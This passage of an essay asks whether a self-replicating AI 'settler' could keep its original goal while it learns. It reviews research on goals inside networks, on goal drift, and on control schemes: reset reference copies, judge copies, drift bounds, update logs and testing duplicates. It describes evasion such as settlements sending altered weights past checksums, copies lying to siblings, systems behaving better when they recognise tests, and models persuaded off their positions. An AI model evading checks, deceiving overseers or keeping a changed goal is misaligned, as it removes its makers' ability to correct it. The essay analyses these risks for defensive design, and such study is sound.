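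Language models show a similar separation when their goals are given to them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model about 500 cases in 16 ways. In one set of cases, they asked how likely a patient was to have kidney disease and whether to test the patient, varying how bad they said a mistake would be. From some of the answers they inferred a single number for the model's degree of belief, then used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time.

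A model that estimates a 40% chance of disease should order the test if a missed case is twice as bad as an unnecessary test, since the threshold for testing is then 33%. It should skip the test if the two mistakes are equally bad. Capable models behaved roughly this way, keeping the same estimate as the payoffs changed, while weaker models did so much less reliably. But the payoffs were in the prompt, so the experiment does not show whether a goal that training put into the weights is as easy to replace.

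### Preferences and mistakes

Richens and colleagues point out that we can infer an agent's goal, world model or behaviour from the other two. The makers of a trained settler would start with only its behaviour. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), we can infer what a dog believes about unattended food because we are fairly sure what dogs want. With language models, we are unsure what they want and what they believe.

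Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that choosing the simplest explanation of an irrational agent's behaviour is not enough to infer its preferences. They wrote about humans, but the argument applies to any agent that makes mistakes. They treat an agent as a reward function, which gives its preferences, combined with a planner, which turns those preferences into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, not the reward function or the planner.

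Suppose a settler builds homes, but now and then digs a pit too close to one and the walls crack. Here are four accounts of it:

| What the settler wants | How it chooses its actions |
|---|---|
| Finished homes | Sensibly, with occasional mistakes |
| No finished homes | It reverses all its preferences, then plans like the settler above |
| Nothing | It follows fixed habits |
| To do exactly what it does | Perfectly |

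All four accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the settler for longer can't decide between them. Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest account, the usual scientific way to break such a tie, doesn't help either. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an account. Every account has to reproduce the settler's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a bare description of that behaviour. The last two accounts add only a line or two to that description, and the second differs from the first by a couple of minus signs. The first is probably longer than the last two, because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes.

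People manage to understand one another's preferences anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable want or an error, and that an observer must already have such assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them.

Their result covers only behaviour, but engineers can also look inside a network. If they found a part that scored plans by how many homes each would finish, and saw the settler carry out the highest-scoring plans, they would have good reason to prefer the first account. The experiments that follow looked for evidence of this kind.

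### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin, also trained a network to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When researchers moved it, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested this network, which has 3.5 million weights, on about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged. Guesses about which way it would go, based on three distances such as how far the cheese was from the fork, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network seems to have had two goals and switched between them depending on the maze.

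About halfway through the network, 11 of its 128 channels (groups of signals laid out like a map of the maze) were active where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced these signals with signals from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Raising one signal out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network to a square they chose, though not to every square. Moving the actual cheese steered the network better than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

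This experiment comes closest to locating a goal in a network, but the edits may have changed a belief rather than a goal. If we tell someone who wants cheese that it is in the kitchen, they will go there, though we have changed only what they believe. The 11 channels may likewise record where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's signals with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the network seek cheese less, but they report that this often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from it. Adding the vector did not make the network seek cheese more, though strengthening a desire presumably would. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment does not test whether a goal stays in place during learning.

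### Transplanting weights in Craftax

*Searching for Goals* used a more complicated game, Craftax, which is two-dimensional and modelled on Minecraft. The agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns rewards for a series of achievements. The researchers trained a network of about 5 million weights for a billion steps, then tried to make it pursue goals they chose.

They first looked for the goal in the network's internal signals by training linear probes to predict which of several intermediate goals the agent was working towards. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that read only the game screen, since a player's surroundings and inventory usually make the next sensible step obvious. The signals therefore contained no extra information about goals that a linear probe could detect. When the researchers pushed the signals in the directions the probes had learned,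 the agent did not change its goals.

Next they tried changing the weights. They trained copies of the agent further on a new reward, such as points only for killing cows, and penalised large changes to the weights. They then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new reward.

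So a small set of weights can change what this agent pursues, but there are three reasons not to call that set its goal. The researchers found the weights that training changed to give the agent a new goal, and the old goal may have been stored elsewhere. They mainly measured the agent's reward on the new task, which does not show whether it kept its other abilities. Small edits can also change skills, as when GPT-6 Astra made a small model much better at maths.

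The researchers think they probably strengthened a set of reflexes, such as "when a cow is near, attack it", and found no sign of long-term planning that they could redirect to a new goal. Each set of weights was for one goal. A settler's makers would prefer a single place where they could write any goal, and this agent doesn't seem to have one.

### Reading a language model's map

Language models are closer to what a settler would need, and researchers have begun to read their beliefs and plans separately. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B grids of up to 15 by 15 squares as text and had it move towards a goal square. They trained a small neural network to identify what was on each square using the model's internal signals.

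The resulting map was about 70% accurate overall. It was vague about walls but usually placed the goal and the agent within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on its decoded map. Many of its failures therefore looked like sensible steps by an agent with a slightly mistaken map, though someone watching only its behaviour could have thought it wasn't trying to reach the goal.

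Arghal and colleagues also decoded some of the model's plans. After the model had reasoned, they decoded its next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using signals from before the reasoning, they decoded five moves in a row correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

The decoded map contains the location of the goal square, which is a fact about the grid. The goal of reaching that square came from the prompt, and nobody used a probe to look for it. Some of what the model pursued seemed to come from its training, though. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suspect it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. A settler might similarly have slight tendencies to pursue things that its makers never chose and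 its instructions don't mention.

When Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's signals with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, the model's moves changed only if they did this in every layer at once.

In a follow-up using the same model, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate beliefs, values and choices separately. They recorded 3,194 decisions in a grid with a key and a locked door. They decoded the model's beliefs from its signals, as Arghal and colleagues had, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. This let them calculate how far each move fell short of the best one, and divide the shortfall into the loss from not choosing the best move given the model's beliefs, called the belief–action gap, and the loss from uncertainty in those beliefs.

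| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Loss from uncertain beliefs | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total shortfall | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its beliefs, even though the beliefs Okcu and colleagues could decode became vaguer. In three failures they examined closely, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

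The value estimates are the weak part of this. They predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing. They also depend on the assumption that the model tends to move to positions it values more, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't avoid assumptions of this kind.

Okcu and colleagues also gave the model the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision, and its choice followed the transplanted text. Editing its internal signals had much less effect, even when the signals contained information that the probes could read easily. Engineers therefore can't assume that being able to read something in a network lets them control it. The result also means that reasoning text written by something else could redirect a frozen settler.

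### Traits as directions

Much of the recent work on changing language models from the inside uses persona vectors. To find the vector for rudeness, researchers have a model answer questions once under instructions to be rude and once under instructions to be polite. They average its internal signals in each case and subtract the polite average from the rude one. Adding the resulting vector to the model's signals while it writes usually makes it ruder, even without instructions to be rude.

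These vectors locate something real, but they work unevenly. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) compared two open models. Surface traits such as sarcasm and flattery were easy to increase in both, but personality changes that worked readily in one model were hard to produce in the other. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that some vectors had almost no effect and others made the model's writing incoherent. The vectors that worked best in both of its models were for features such as bullet points and a formal tone. Wanting to finish the homes may not be a direction of this kind.

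There is some evidence that a model's character can change while its knowledge stays mostly the same. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), training models to have a malicious character left their scores on a broad test of knowledge almost unchanged, whereas training them on wrong advice lowered the scores. This is probably the best evidence that something like a value can be changed on its own, although the method was ordinary training, which doesn't require locating the character within the model first.

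Researchers have disagreed about where safe behaviour resides in a model. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), removing the 3% of a model's weights chosen for their importance to safety destroyed its safe behaviour. But *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found no part of the weights or signals that served safety alone. The parts that affected harmful behaviour most also affected useful behaviour most. These findings are compatible, because some weights may be necessary both for safety and for much else. If a settler's goal is like this, its makers could find the weights the goal depends on and still be unable to freeze them without preventing much of the learning the settler needs.

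### Staying put while the rest learns

Persona vectors also provide the most encouraging evidence that a model's traits can keep a stable representation as it learns. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four traits (evil, flattery, rudeness and humour) through the training of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. They extracted the first usable vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Vectors from very early in training still worked on the finished model, which had learned nearly everything it knew since then, although the earliest ones pointed about 70 degrees away from the final direction.

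The direction for a trait persisted through the later stages of training, which teach a model how to behave, but those stages greatly reduced the model's tendency to be evil or to flatter. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the persona and later training strengthens or weakens its expression. A settler's makers care about how strongly it expresses a trait. If mining had almost eliminated their settler's tendency to be honest, they would not be reassured to learn that it still had a direction for honesty.

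Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested more directly whether a change stays in place. They wrote a direction for brevity into the weights of five models, which shortened the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. Then they trained the models further on ordinary examples of following instructions. Three models kept the full effect, one lost most of it, and one lost all of it. A second edit changed how readily the models refused requests, and the same further training removed 69% of its effect on average. Further training that rewarded good answers left both changes nearly intact.

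Training never reversed more than 0.79% of an edit to the weights, even in models whose behaviour had largely returned to what it was before the edit. Training had worked around the edit instead. So if makers found and froze the weights that held a settler's goal, a checksum on those weights could still match while the settler pursued something else. How much the behaviour changed depended on how strongly the new training pushed against it, and centuries of training on mining might push strongly against a settler's original goal.

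Preferences also shift when nothing in the training pushes against them. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how strongly models preferred particular animals during training on data that contained no such preference. Some preferences rose, some fell, and some jumped and then came back. Preferences that started stronger fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.83 in one setting and 0.87 in another. A preference for an animal is not much like a settler's mission, but the result is a reason not to assume that training a settler on data about rocks will leave everything else unchanged.

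*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* gives a theoretical reason for this kind of movement. Training on an unrelated task may at first push the weights in directions that have almost nothing to do with safety. But the slope that training follows changes as the weights move, and it can begin to point into safety-sensitive directions. Makers who checked only the first steps would miss this danger. For the same reason, it may not be enough to identify the sensitive directions once, at launch, and steer training away from them.

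### Knowledge with a goal inside it

Some researchers doubt that goals and knowledge can be separated even in principle. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, argue that an agent learns what the world is like together with what is desirable, because its goals determine which differences it notices. They draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we call different objects "cups" because they all serve our purpose of drinking.

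Their example is a walk to the park. If you only want to get there, all the routes are the same to you. If you also want coffee on the way, it matters which routes pass your favourite café. In their theory, a state of the world is a class of experiences that are equivalent for the agent's goal, so changing the goal changes the states. A settler that had only ever cared about ore might not distinguish a lifeless mineral film from a living one. If its makers then gave it the goal of protecting life, its world model would lack the distinction that goal requires.

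Amir and colleagues offer a theory and no experiments on trained networks. But Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, found an effect of this kind in learned world models. They trained the models on recordings of an agent pushing a T-shaped block to a target, then used them to plan a different task, moving around while avoiding the block. The models did badly, although each position and each movement was familiar from the recordings. The agent in the recordings nearly always moved towards the block when far from it, so the models had partly learned to predict what that agent would do instead of what a given movement would cause. Nam and colleagues saw failures across several kinds of world model and several tasks, even when they gave the models exact positions instead of images.

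A settler could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it always drills slowly in pale ice because its drills wear out otherwise. Its drills then last for months in pale ice, and a world model trained on its records may learn that pale ice causes little wear. The error does no harm as long as the settler keeps drilling slowly. If a new goal made speed important, the model would wrongly predict that fast drilling was safe.

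Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can pursue many different goals must know its world accurately. Nam and colleagues show what can happen when all of an agent's experience comes from pursuing one goal. Together, these results suggest that a settler's makers could make its knowledge easier to separate from its goal by training it on many different goals. After launch, though, a settler with one fixed goal would gather centuries of experience in pursuit of that goal, and would have to run experiments to keep its world model accurate for other goals.

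*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) defends the more common view that goals are distinct states of mind that combine freely with knowledge. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. Psychologists use this flexibility to tell goals from habits. They train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, it was pursuing water, but if it keeps going there, it was following a habit.

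Abel and Ho also show why it matters whether a network stores a goal or only the behaviour that goes with it. A rat might know one route that collects a big cheese and a small blue one, and another that collects the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes may take the rat straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. Combining the two goals and then planning gives a route that collects all three. If the weights that researchers transplanted in Craftax held behaviours rather than goals, mixing several transplants could fail in the same way.

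### Goals as pictures and as targets

Richard Ngo suggests in *On Goal-Models* (2026) that we think of goals as models of how the agent wants the world to be, rather than as scores. A goal-model is the same kind of thing as a world model, but it represents the desired world. Ngo's example is an architect with a vision of a great cathedral. The architect keeps comparing the building with the vision and bringing it closer to that vision, as a guided rocket keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. The architect can't give every possible building a score, and would not settle for a gamble between two lesser cathedrals.

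Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits to not knowing what a world model is. If it is right, goals and beliefs should look alike inside a network and perhaps share machinery, which would make a goal hard to identify by its form. Goals might also be more robust. One commenter on the essay argued that an agent with a goal-model would cope better when something it cares about turns out not to exist, because the model contains the connections between its values and the agent can use them to repair those values. The people who learned that there were no ghosts would need some way to make such repairs.

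Other researchers expect capable planners to have a goal that engineers can replace. John Wentworth's proposal to "retarget the search", which inspired the Craftax experiments, rests on this idea. Planning anything difficult means dividing it into smaller problems. A settler that wants a home needs bricks, so it needs a furnace, so it needs graphite. A separate planner for each would be wasteful, so an efficient network should learn one general planner that accepts any target. Engineers could then find where the network supplies the outermost target and write in their own. People seem to have something like this general planner, because they can work out how to do unfamiliar tasks that an employer gives them.

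Sceptics answer that a real planner may consider ten plans, or a million, and that most of the intelligence lies in whatever suggests them. They argue that a network that learned to suggest plans while pursuing ore will go on suggesting mines after someone changes the target to homes. Supporters reply that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for instance, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination.

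A program can plan well without keeping its goals separate from its knowledge. It could repeatedly draw possible worlds at random and improve its plan a little for each, giving more weight to the worlds that fit the evidence. It would end up with much the same plan as a program that first worked out what the world was like, but it would never store a single identifiable picture of the world. It would also need more computation, and the disagreement centers on this difference. If separation takes less computation, training should tend to produce it in large and capable networks, even though it did not do so in a Craftax agent with 5 million weights.

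A settler's goals could also become harder to separate from its knowledge as it keeps learning. Centuries of mining would reward shortcuts that help with mining, so a network that launched with a general planner and a replaceable goal might use both less and less. Tests before launch would not have shown this change.

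## Can a lineage keep an unchanged reference copy while working copies learn?

Nobody has shown that engineers could find a settler's goal among its weights and freeze only that part. They could instead store the whole original system as an unchanging reference copy and let working copies learn from local experience. The reference copy would take up little room, since a network of 27 billion weights fits in 54 gigabytes. If a working copy's goal seemed to have changed, the settler could ask the reference copy for a judgement, or replace the working copy with a new copy of the reference.

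### Resetting, supervising, testing and judging

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) described an early version of this idea for software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. After a short period, a fresh copy of the same saved state replaces each worker, before the worker's experiences can change its values. If a job takes longer to learn, engineers save a new state once a worker has learned it and start later workers from that state.

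Finnveden and colleagues developed the idea into a scheme for an institution to pursue one goal for millions of years. The institution often resets the AI systems that do routine work to a state it has tested thoroughly. The systems then have little time to change, and the tests need to cover only short stretches of experience. This assumes that the tested state had the right goal, and that the work divides into stretches short enough to do with little memory of the previous one.

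Some work needs long experience, such as finding out why a settler's sintered parts crack. For that work, a copy with less experience reads the working copy's proposals and can block them. It has to recognise disastrous proposals, but it doesn't have to know whether each proposal is the best one. It would probably stop a plan to mine a moon that was leaking methane and oxygen, but it might miss a long series of sensible-looking decisions that left no iron for the homes.

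The institution also tests its systems after they have learned something, by simulating important situations and watching what they do. Finnveden and colleagues argue that the tested system could not easily spot the simulation, because the testers are usually at least as capable and would notice any clue themselves. That may not hold for a working copy that has been learning for three centuries. Some situations are also impractical to simulate, such as those that take centuries to unfold, and a system with a changed goal could behave well until it met one. The proposed remedy is extra supervision whenever something unprecedented happens.

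For hard or dangerous decisions, the institution starts a new copy of the original and asks it to judge the case. It can also start many copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them discuss it. If their verdicts depend on the order, something other than the evidence is affecting them, and the institution can choose a second-best option that avoids catastrophe, if one exists. The settler that found dying mineral films, and could save them only with the iron meant for the homes, may not have had such an option.

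Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift, though they can't exclude sources that nobody has thought of. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth, because it could give up progress altogether and so avoid new dilemmas. A settler can't do that, because it has to adapt to a new star.

### A model of inheritance

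Suppose each settlement's learning has a 1% chance of changing its goal, independently of the others, and that a changed goal never changes back. The 1% is invented, since nobody knows the real figure. If every settlement copies its learned weights into its offspring, a lineage has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of keeping its original goal for 100 generations.

If tests catch nine in ten goal changes and the settlement then restores the old goal, the risk falls to 0.1% per generation. If offspring start from the original weights, they inherit no changes, and the only risk to each settlement comes from its own learning.

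| What offspring receive | Changed after 24 generations | Changed after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights, untested | 21% | 63% |
| Learned weights, with tests that catch nine changes in ten | 2% | 10% |
| Original weights | 1% | 1% |

The column for 24 generations matters because Ellery calculated that this many could be enough to fill the galaxy. Over that span, testing does nearly as well as starting afresh, and doing both would cut the risk to 0.1%.

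In a full galaxy of 100 billion settlements, 1% would be a billion settlements with a changed goal. Their offspring would still start with the original goal if the changed settlements followed the rule and sent the original weights. But a settlement that had come to care about ore would have a reason to send its own weights. If half the changed settlements did that, and their descendants did the same, about 39% of lineages would have lost the original goal after 100 generations.

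The makers therefore need a way to enforce the rule. A new machine can compute a checksum of its weights, but the check is useless if its parent supplied the expected value. It could get that value by radio from a different settlement instead. A dishonest parent could also build an offspring that skips the check, so the neighbours would have to ask for the result and treat a missing reply as a warning.

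### Mistakes that come together

The model assumes that settlements change independently. At the other extreme, they might all share one flaw. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the design changes its goal whenever it learns, and a 99% chance that it never does. Each settlement still has a 1% risk. But among 1,000 settlements that start from the original weights, about ten would change their goals if the risks were independent, while either none or all would if the risk came from a shared flaw. Starting afresh would not protect against such a flaw, because every fresh copy would have it.

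Different tests can also miss the same changes. If a second test were independent of the first and just as good, it would cut the 10% miss rate in the table to 1%. If it missed six in ten of the changes that the first one missed, the rate would be about 6%. If it missed all of them, the rate would stay at 10%, however many times the settlement repeated the test.

Identical reference copies probably share most of their blind spots, just as processors that vote share the flaws of the weights they all run. The makers could send a second AI of a different design to do the testing. How much this would help depends partly on how often different models make the same mistakes, which Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models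 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their designs differed.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable, and suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to prevent this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these may not be errors, because the human raters who set the standard sometimes disagreed with one another.

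These studies measured mistakes about facts and grades, and nobody has measured whether AI systems of different designs miss the same changes in goals. Shared training is one likely cause of the overlap in mistakes, so the makers may be able to reduce it by training a tester on different data from the start. A second design should still catch more changes than another copy of the first, but multiplying the two error rates could understate how often both miss the same change.

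### What a fresh copy loses

A fresh copy of the reference has to relearn the local rock, the furnace and the drills. Suppose relearning takes five years, and the risk that learning changes a copy's goal is 1% per century. A working copy that learns for 1,000 years without a reset then has about a 10% chance of ending up with a different goal. Resetting every 50 years keeps the chance for any one copy to at most 0.5%, but the settler spends a tenth of its time relearning. Resetting every ten years keeps it to at most 0.1%, but relearning then takes up half the settler's time.

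Shulman's saved states would lessen this problem. The settler could train one copy on the local rock, test that copy much more thoroughly than it could test each worker, and reset later workers to its saved state. Any change the tests missed would then be in all of those workers.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that short-lived copies of a single mind would innovate much less. Copies that adapt to different tasks each learn something useful, but what they learn may not be easy to merge into one mind. The best all-round copy may be worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also doubts that values separate easily from the rest of a large mind, and expects that finding and removing differences in values could take a lot of resources. A settlement could keep separate specialists for drilling and smelting, but it would have to test each one.

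Notes shorten relearning using the fewest resources, but they can pass on the old copy's behaviour. When Menon and colleagues had trading agents take over the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, many of them drifted too. In another of their tests, agents had to cut emissions for a while and then return to maximising profit. Most newer models that took over after the switch recognised that profit was now the goal and invested new money accordingly. But they often kept the environmental stocks their predecessor had bought, although their instructions required them to use the whole budget for the current goal. A fresh settler might similarly send new iron to the homes while keeping its parent's ore mine running.

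A copy can find it just as hard to depart from its own record. Menon and colleagues had models trade for profit for 15 steps, then changed the standing instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. A fresh settler would be in a similar position if it had the original goal in its weights and three hundred years of records from a copy that had pursued a different one.

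### Judges that know too little or learn too much

A reference copy that has just started up doesn't know why the settlement works as it does. If the working copy proposes tearing out half the furnaces, the reference copy might block the plan because it doesn't know they are leaking. Finnveden and colleagues note that almost any good decision can sound terrible in a short summary. They suggest strict rules about what counts as a fair summary, or a very high bar before the copy acting as judge concludes that a better-informed copy has gone wrong.

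Without that high bar, false alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 proposals come from a changed goal, and that the judge blocks 90% of those and 5% of the sound ones. It blocks 90 bad proposals and 495 sound ones, so about 85% of its refusals are mistakes. The settlement would lose much useful work if it obeyed every refusal, and would lose the judge's protection if it learned to ignore them.

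Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the answers of others. This judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked them wrong whenever they were right about a question it got wrong. It also overrated weaker models that shared its mistakes. A settler's reference copy could read the evidence for a working copy's plan, which should help, but not if the evidence depended on a science no one had discovered at launch. If Byrnes is right about fixed weights, the reference copy could not master such a science from notes, and it would have to refuse the plan or trust the working copy.

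The judge can learn more before it decides, but what it learns can change its judgment for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas, safety questions and politics, gave them a task, and asked again, with the weights fixed throughout.

| What the model did in between | GPT-5 changed its answer | Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer |
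|---|---|---|
| Debated another model for ten rounds | 54.7% | 24.9% |
| Listened to a model trying to persuade it | 72.7% | 27.2% |
| Read long texts on the topic | 13.5% | 18.4% |
| Did its own research on the topic | 1.7% | 10.6% |

The questions in the top two rows were about morals and safety, and those in the bottom two were about politics, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The results still suggest that the makers should let a judge look things up itself instead of listening to a working copy's arguments. A judge must be able to change its answers to be useful, but GPT-5's tendency to abandon its position under ordinary persuasion would be alarming in the machine that guards a settler's goal.

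Shulman suggests limiting inspectors to short, public messages so that they can't pass on hidden codes. The same limit would make it harder for a changed working copy to manipulate a judge, but also harder for it to convey the facts. Finnveden and colleagues mention that a supervisor could avoid this problem by watching only the parts of a working copy's internal signals that reflect its goals, and raising an alarm if they shifted, without reading the argument that shifted them. That would require interpretability tools far more reliable than the linear probes that failed after fine-tuning.

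### A judge on every ship

On Earth, an institution with a complicated goal could have one central judge. Finnveden and colleagues prefer this where communication allows, because everyone would get the same ruling on an unclear case. The institution could also check its other systems more simply, by asking whether they know what the judge would say and intend to do it. A settler would have to wait years for each ruling from Earth, so every ship has to carry its own reference copy and the computer to run it.

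Identical judges can still disagree if settlements describe their cases differently. One settlement might describe the mineral films as a crust that spreads across warm rock, and another as a population whose faster-growing patches replace the slower ones. The first judge might allow mining and the second forbid it. Both rulings would become precedents, and after a few thousand years the two branches could have different ideas of what life is.

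The settlements could reduce this by sending one another the evidence as well as the ruling. Neighbours within 20 light years could run their own reference copies on the case and reply within about 40 years. That is too slow for a broken furnace but acceptable before destroying something irreplaceable. The neighbours also wouldn't want the ore themselves. Their answers would expose a misleading description of the case, but not a flaw in the weights that all the reference copies share.

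A reference copy also preserves its makers' mistakes. If the original mistakenly cares about ore, it will approve of a working copy that does too, and may try to correct one that has come to care about houses. The reference copy would also resist moral improvement. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods suppress changes that come from honest reflection as well as changes most people would want to prevent.

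### Drift bounds and update logs

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has suggested several controls for AI systems that learn while people use them, none of which it considers fully developed. One is a drift bound, a limit regulators could set on how far a system may measurably move from its tested version without a new evaluation. A lineage could apply a drift bound indefinitely, because it would always have the tested version on board for comparison.

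It is hard to measure how far a working copy has moved from the reference copy. Counting changed weights doesn't work, because a tiny edit can change a model a great deal. A settler could instead give both copies the same 1,000 decisions, with the same facts, and run a full set of tests if they disagreed on more than 20. Without the same facts, the count would include disagreements that arose only because the working copy had more information. Some disagreements should also count for more, because one about destroying a biosphere is worse than fifty about furnace temperatures.

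The settler has to compare the working copy with the original each time, not with the previous version. Otherwise, a copy that differed from its predecessor on only ten decisions each decade would pass every check, and after 300 years it could disagree with the original on 300 decisions.

The Oxford group also proposes keeping detailed logs of what a system has learned. Suppose a settler has saved a working copy's weights every year, and a test in year 300 finds that the copy lies to its siblings. The settler can test the version from year 150, then the one from year 75 or 225, depending on the result. By continuing to halve the range, it can find the year the lying began with about nine tests. The saved weights would take up about 16 terabytes. If the log shows that the copy had been training on false survey reports, the settler can remove them and restart from the last honest version. The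 log has to be stored where the working copy can't edit it, and a judge that reads the log is exposed to the same material that changed the copy.

Another proposal is to build systems with a stable part that holds the safe behaviour and a changeable part that learns. This may not work within one network, since Glass and colleagues found that training could bypass an edit to the weights while leaving the edit almost intact. A reference copy instead separates the stable and changeable parts into two whole systems, and that separation is much easier to check. But the stable system then only supervises, while the learning system still makes most of the decisions.

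Finally, regulators could replace a single approval with continuous monitoring. The Oxford group warns that a learning system also learns from its evaluations, and may come to recognise them and behave more carefully when tested. A settler could avoid some of this by testing a duplicate of the working copy and then deleting the duplicate, so that the working copy never undergoes a test.

### The ethics of resetting

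Deleting duplicates and resetting workers may be wrong if the copies have interests. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that acceptable AI development has to avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Each reset of a settler's working copy reduces the danger of misalignment but might mistreat the copy.

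In *Claude's Right to Die?* (2025), Goldstein and Lederman argue that if anything about a language model has interests, it is probably the instance, meaning a single run of the model in one conversation. Instances of one model don't share what they learn and can compete with one another, so they are more like clones with similar brains than one person doing many things at once. Restarting a conversation from an earlier point may therefore not count as survival for the instance that had gone further. They note that many people would not regard being returned to their 2015 selves as surviving. On this view, a working copy with three hundred years of experience gains nothing from the safety of the reference copy that replaces it.

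Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives being replaced by an identical copy. Shulman cites a survey about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Shulman adds that some minds might consent to deletion for the sake of their values, as a soldier may accept death for a country. But a settler's makers would probably train that willingness into it, so its consent would be weak evidence that deletion did it no harm.

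*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* treats death as a matter of degree. It describes Shriya, a conscious AI person who dies in a parachuting accident and is restored from a backup made five months earlier. She has lost something, but perhaps no more than someone with amnesia. If the last backup dated from when she was five years old, the loss would be much more like death. On this view, frequent resets would each do less harm to a settler's working copies and leave less time for drift, but there would be many more resets.

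*Enforced Amnesia as a Way to Mitigate the Potential Risk*, a position paper about AI that may be conscious, argues that regular resets could reduce the suffering that bad memories cause, because past experiences can affect an agent only through its memory. Resets wouldn't reduce suffering during the experience itself, and they would erase good memories too.

A settler could also store its retired working copies instead of deleting them. Storing one every fifty years for 10,000 years would take about 11 terabytes. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly out of concern for their possible welfare, as Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* discusses. Goldstein and Lederman think that the end of a conversation is closer to dreamless sleep than to death if someone later continues it. But a copy that nobody ever restarts is hardly better off than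 a deleted one, and restarting a copy with a changed goal is what the scheme is supposed to prevent.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that some of their methods would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds, and that AI systems may matter morally too. They reply that very different minds may suffer from different things, and that it might be feasible to design AI systems for which resetting is harmless. Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) similarly holds that human norms will not always be appropriate for digital minds. These are fair reasons not to assume that resetting a mind kills it, but they don't show that resetting is harmless, and nobody yet knows how to build a mind for which it certainly would be.

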